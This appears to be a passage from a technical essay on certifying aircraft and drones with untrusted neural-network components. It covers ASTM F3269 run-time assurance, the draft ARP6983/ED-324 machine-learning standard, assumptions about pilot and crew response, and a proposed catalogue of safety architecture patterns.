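F3269 describes an architecture, so nobody can test a drone against it directly. Under ASTM's process, the manufacturer instead derives requirements for its own run-time assurance (RTA) system, writes them into the specification of the larger system that contains it, and then verifies and validates them. For example, F3269 calls for the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For the delivery drone, that could become a testable requirement to begin braking within half a second and stop within 25 metres.

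F3269 has 32 numbered requirements. The table shows what some of the main ones could mean for the drone.

| The designer must | Possible result for the drone |
|---|---|
| Develop each RTA component to the level that the safety assessment calls for | A Level A monitor, if entering the town could kill people |
| Work out the RTA coverage and stay within it | No flights in winds that prevent the drone from stopping in time |
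| Ensure that the output has exactly one source at all times | The motors never receive commands from the network and the recovery function together |
| Prevent harmful transients during switching | Sudden braking does not tip the drone over |
| Detect and handle failures of the RTA components | The drone lands if its monitor stops working |

In ASTM's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. F3269 uses "should" for setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing chattering, although false alarms can lead pilots to switch the protection off. One of its 32 numbered requirements, on whether the recovery function signals to the monitor that it cannot provide an output, also uses "should". Other requirements cover part of this problem, but a manufacturer would be wise to treat this one as mandatory, because otherwise the monitor might select a recovery function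 that isn't working.

The standard specifies what each component must do but not how to build it. A designer may spread the monitor over several computers or, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain, build the input manager's checks into the other components. One stated aim of the revision was to allow different implementations. The committee was stricter about untrusted data. In an earlier draft, the complex function's output went straight to the monitor, but in the published version it passes through the input manager first.

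The single-source rule suits a system that switches between command sources better than one that blends commands, such as the system that kept the F-16 between its altitude limits. A designer might present the blending as part of the recovery function, but would have to persuade the regulator that this meets the rule. ASTM acknowledges that the architecture won't fit every use.

### Whether the complex function still needs assurance

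F3269 does not specify how well the complex function must work, and this omission is the main point of dispute about the standard's role in certification. ASTM offers RTA as an alternative to design-time assurance, although the standard's introduction also allows manufacturers to combine the two. Using RTA instead lets a company use an autopilot whose source code it has never seen, and install updates without repeating much of the assurance work.

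Brat and Pai hold that the complex function must still be assured. The manufacturer has to show that the whole system is safe, and assuring the complex function adds a layer of defence against unforeseen interactions. For example, a network could flood a data link that it shares with the monitor and delay the monitor's response without giving a bad steering command.

Brat and Pai also cite F3269's warning that designers should not use RTA to make up for a poor complex function. They argue that the usual assurance objectives provide the basis for deciding what counts as poor. This is a strong point because F3269 offers no other test. The warning is also worded as a "should", so a manufacturer could ignore it and still comply with the standard.

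The probability targets support part of each position. Suppose the protection fails on one demand in 10,000, independently of failures in the complex function. To keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion hours, the complex function may misbehave dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours. If it does so every ten hours, the protection may fail only once in 100 million demands, which would be extremely hard to demonstrate. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how often the complex function misbehaves.

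That evidence can come from operating experience instead of development records. About 300,000 relevant hours without a dangerous error would support the figure of one in 100,000, and a mass-produced car component may have far more. The manufacturer would still have to show that experience on the road is relevant to flight. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper by Loyd Hook and others for the insight that a complex function need not be a complete black box, so a manufacturer can take partial credit for existing assurance.

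Brat and Pai are therefore right that some duty remains, but it should be possible to meet it with different kinds of evidence. They don't say how much evidence would be enough. Fenn and colleagues draw a more definite answer from current practice, at least Level C for a complex function protected by Level A components.

### The unfinished standard for machine learning

Manufacturers have had no agreed way to bring a neural network up to Level C. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. Its main document is ARP6983 in SAE's series and ED-324 in EUROCAE's. SAE first called it AS6983 but has since reclassified it as a recommended practice.

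SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard that manufacturers could use for machine-learned components up to Level C. This limit would suit RTA well because the monitor, switch and recovery function could meet Level A by conventional methods, and the network would need only Level C evidence, which the draft is meant to help manufacturers produce.

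However, the draft covers only *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and the learning must finish before the network enters service. It would not cover the learning autopilot or the adaptive flight controller in F3269's appendices, because both keep learning in flight. It also leaves out *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error. Researchers often train controllers this way, so the first edition may be more useful for perception, while RTA is better suited to control.

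The document is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. The first edition does not cover human factors or information security, and the group's separate reports on them are also drafts.

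Regulators would still have to accept the document after publication. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the approaches of the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as complementary but different, so a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two cases. Europe already offers another route for drones in EASA's "specific" category, where the requirements depend on a risk assessment of the particular operation. RTA can enforce the limits this assessment relies on, such as the permitted area or altitude, as it does in the ALAADy cargo project.

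Complex software is also used in aircraft that are too simple to need development assurance under current practice. An ASTM work item (2026) reports that regulators see this as a possible gap, and the committee is balloting a response. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as the active one.

### The pilot that the standards assume

F3269's scope allows a person to be the complex function or a recovery function. A person can be the complex function without difficulty, because the standard sets no requirements for it. The recovery role is hard to reconcile with the text. A recovery function may accept only assured data from the input manager, but a pilot also uses what they see through the window. The designer must also ensure that the recovery function's output is available whenever the monitor selects it, which isn't possible with a pilot, who may be ill. Nagarajan and colleagues suggested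 that ASTM's committees for uncrewed aircraft and general aviation work together on RTA for aircraft with pilots, either in F3269 or in separate guidance. The active edition of F3269 doesn't contain that guidance.

The broader aviation standards, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, do include the crew, but Neogi and colleagues point out that both assume the traditional relationship between pilot and aircraft. ARP4754B (2023) covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761A (2023) covers their safety assessment. In a *functional hazard assessment*, analysts list the ways each function could fail and classify how serious each failure would be. Under ARP4761A, they also consider how the failure would affect the crew and how the crew would respond.

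The 737 MAX accidents showed how much can depend on whether crews respond as expected. Afterwards, regulators asked two SAE committees, one for development assurance and one for human factors, to address such questions. Manufacturers have their own ways of checking how crews respond, including simulator tests with pilots. But Neogi and colleagues found no established industry document that explains how to validate assumptions about crew responses or how much evidence those assumptions need.

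An SAE subcommittee has started to write one. Its report on human considerations in functional hazard assessments, AIR7127, was a draft in 2024. SAE International's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), published in June, offers recommendations for putting ARP4754B into practice. Its stated scope doesn't mention crew response.

This work is slow partly because the knowledge it requires is missing. Past accidents and incidents provide evidence about pilots in conventional cockpits, but not about a pilot who receives control from a learned autopilot. Neogi and colleagues argue that the research has to come before the standard. They suggest introducing new ways of sharing control first in work where the benefits justify some unknown risk, such as wildfire fighting or hurricane relief. That seems a sensible way to get the evidence if somebody collects it, though these flights will also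 be unusually difficult.

### Reading "pilot" rules by their safety intent

Many design rules for small aeroplanes refer to a pilot, and the ASTM white paper covers how they could apply to an aircraft without one on board. It argues that each rule exists to prevent a hazard and that manufacturers should meet this *safety intent* in whatever way suits the aircraft. For example, one rule is meant to keep a pilot from having to leave the controls to fetch a fire extinguisher. An uncrewed aircraft could meet that intent with an automatic system that detects and puts out fires.

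The white paper's appendix and charts sort 32 such rules by type. About 40% concern information going to people or commands coming from them. These rules are meant to ensure that anyone with duties during the flight has the information and controls to perform them, wherever that person is. So if a remote operator has to take over from a failing autopilot, the manufacturer may have to show that the ground station also meets these rules.

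The white paper also favours repeating the hazard assessment without the pilot. It rejects the common shortcut of making every failure target ten times stricter to compensate for the pilot's absence. For example, a failure may count as minor because a pilot can deal with it, so it is allowed once in 1,000 flight hours. Without the pilot, the same failure might be catastrophic, and the limit would become once in 10 million flight hours. These limits are for small aeroplanes, which have less strict targets than airliners. The target in this example would need to be 10,000 times stricter, but the shortcut would make it only ten times stricter.

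The same example shows how much a safety assessment can depend on a pilot who is still there. Suppose the failure occurs once in 1,000 hours and pilots fail to deal with it one time in 100. The aircraft would then have a catastrophe every 100,000 hours, a hundred times more often than the limit allows. Meeting the limit would require pilots to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 realistic trials in which no pilot fails. No manufacturer will run that many, so an assessment that relies on the pilot in this way needs a second protection or a less frequent failure.

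The white paper is an industry argument, not FAA policy. Seven of its nine contributors work for Northrop Grumman, Joby Aviation, Wisk or Reliable Robotics, which all have an interest in certifying such aircraft without waiting for new rules. Its central idea is still convincing, because hitting the ground is just as destructive when the pilot is somewhere else. But it is hard to show that the manufacturer has replaced everything the pilot did. The contributors admit that the industry has no guidelines for dealing with the enormous number of combinations of weather, traffic and other conditions that an aircraft may meet. Without such guidelines, a manufacturer can satisfy every rule about a pilot and still overlook an unwritten job that pilots did.

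The contributors also exclude pilot licences and operating permission, so their approach covers only part of the approval an operator needs. They suggest that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could help manufacturers choose means of compliance that cover the whole control structure as well as failed parts. They call for more guidance on dividing functions between people and machines, which ASTM's F3758 has since begun to provide.

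### A catalogue of architectural patterns

Designers would also benefit from guidance on the architectures themselves. Fenn and colleagues complain that much of this knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers and standards writers. They recommend a catalogue of patterns for making systems with untrusted components safe, a method for judging whether a pattern suits a particular system, and a reusable outline of the safety argument for each pattern.

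Their own patterns consist of technical components. For systems that transfer control between people and machines, an entry should also record who decides, who is accountable for the outcome and how much time each person has. ASTM's *New Guide for In-Time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Functionality*, which is still in ballot, gives another reason for a broad entry. According to its rationale, existing standards do not cover failures that span the aircraft, its supporting services, the operator and the environment.

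The following draft entry is for a drone that stops, prompts its operator for instructions, and lands if the operator doesn't respond. The figures come from the delivery drone and from NASA's limit of 200 seconds of remaining battery time.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | A drone with no one on board, flying over empty ground beside a town, in winds in which it can hover. Unsuitable for aeroplanes, which cannot stop in the air |
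| Roles | A neural network flies. The monitor watches the distance to the town. The recovery function brakes and hovers, and later lands if necessary. A remote operator decides what happens after the stop |
| Authority | The operator may choose a landing, a return or a new route, but cannot switch off the boundary. The operator answers for the flight |
| Time budget | The monitor triggers at least 25 metres from the town at 10 metres per second. With 500 seconds of battery time left, the operator has 300 seconds before the drone lands by itself |
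| Assurance levels | Level A for the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function; at least Level C for the network; none for the operator |
| Hazards | A false position misleads the monitor and the recovery function together. The operator expects the drone to turn back by itself. Someone walks underneath. Many drones stop at once |
| Evidence | Coverage analysis; tests of timing and switching; trials with operators who are busy with other drones; records from service |

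The automatic landing allows the design to include an operator with no assurance level. If the operator is distracted, the customer loses a delivery, but people in the town are still protected.

The time budget also limits how many drones one person can supervise. If each decision takes two minutes, an operator can handle two drones that stop at the same moment, finishing the second after 240 seconds. A third would get its decision after 360 seconds, when it would already be landing. The manufacturer can accept such landings or provide more operators, and the entry makes that choice visible before several drones stop at once in service.

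### Keeping a catalogue useful

Fenn and colleagues conclude that the five patterns in the 1996 edition of ARP 4754 remain valid in principle but need changes for machine learning. The arrangements of components have lasted better than the assumptions about what the components can do, such as a monitor's ability to work out the correct output for itself. Each pattern's entry should therefore list its assumptions and the date they were last checked. When an assumption fails, the editors can correct or withdraw the entries that depend on it.

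A greater danger is that a pattern's name or diagram hides the conditions under which it works. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from the car industry for networks that draw a box around each object in a camera image. The box may cut off part of the object, so the method enlarges it by an amount that its inventors have proved sufficient to contain the whole object. The proof applies only to objects that the network has detected, so the design needs a second sensor to detect, for example, a pedestrian whom the network misses. A designer who read only "guaranteed to contain the object" could easily leave that sensor out.

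Context also changes when a pattern moves between industries. Another method for cars accepts more uncertainty from a network when the situation seems low-risk. Fenn and colleagues object that aviation keeps safety margins partly for conditions nobody can foresee, so a situation that seems safe doesn't justify reducing them. They also warn that many small reductions can add up over the years until the system is much riskier than the one the regulator approved. An entry should therefore name the industry where engineers have used the pattern and describe situations in which it would fail.

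Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A manufacturer under pressure might fill in every field, copy the hazards from the example and treat the result as proof of safety. It might also lower the network's assurance level twice, once for protecting the autopilot and once for protecting the whole aircraft. A field recording where the manufacturer has already taken credit would expose the second mistake. A form can't ensure that anyone thinks about hazards, but a regulator can ask which ones the manufacturer added to the printed list.

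In their recommendations for RTA, Brat and Pai instead deliberately avoided prescribing particular techniques and left applicants and regulators to decide which ones are adequate. A catalogue can preserve that freedom if it remains guidance and regulators don't accept an entry by itself as a means of compliance. Designers would then not need to rediscover known weaknesses, but they would still have to make the safety case for their own aircraft. Fenn and colleagues describe their proposal as early work and have not tested whether designers make fewer mistakes with a catalogue. Until somebody does, a regulator should treat a completed entry as a source of questions, such as how the drone's manufacturer knows that the ground below is empty.
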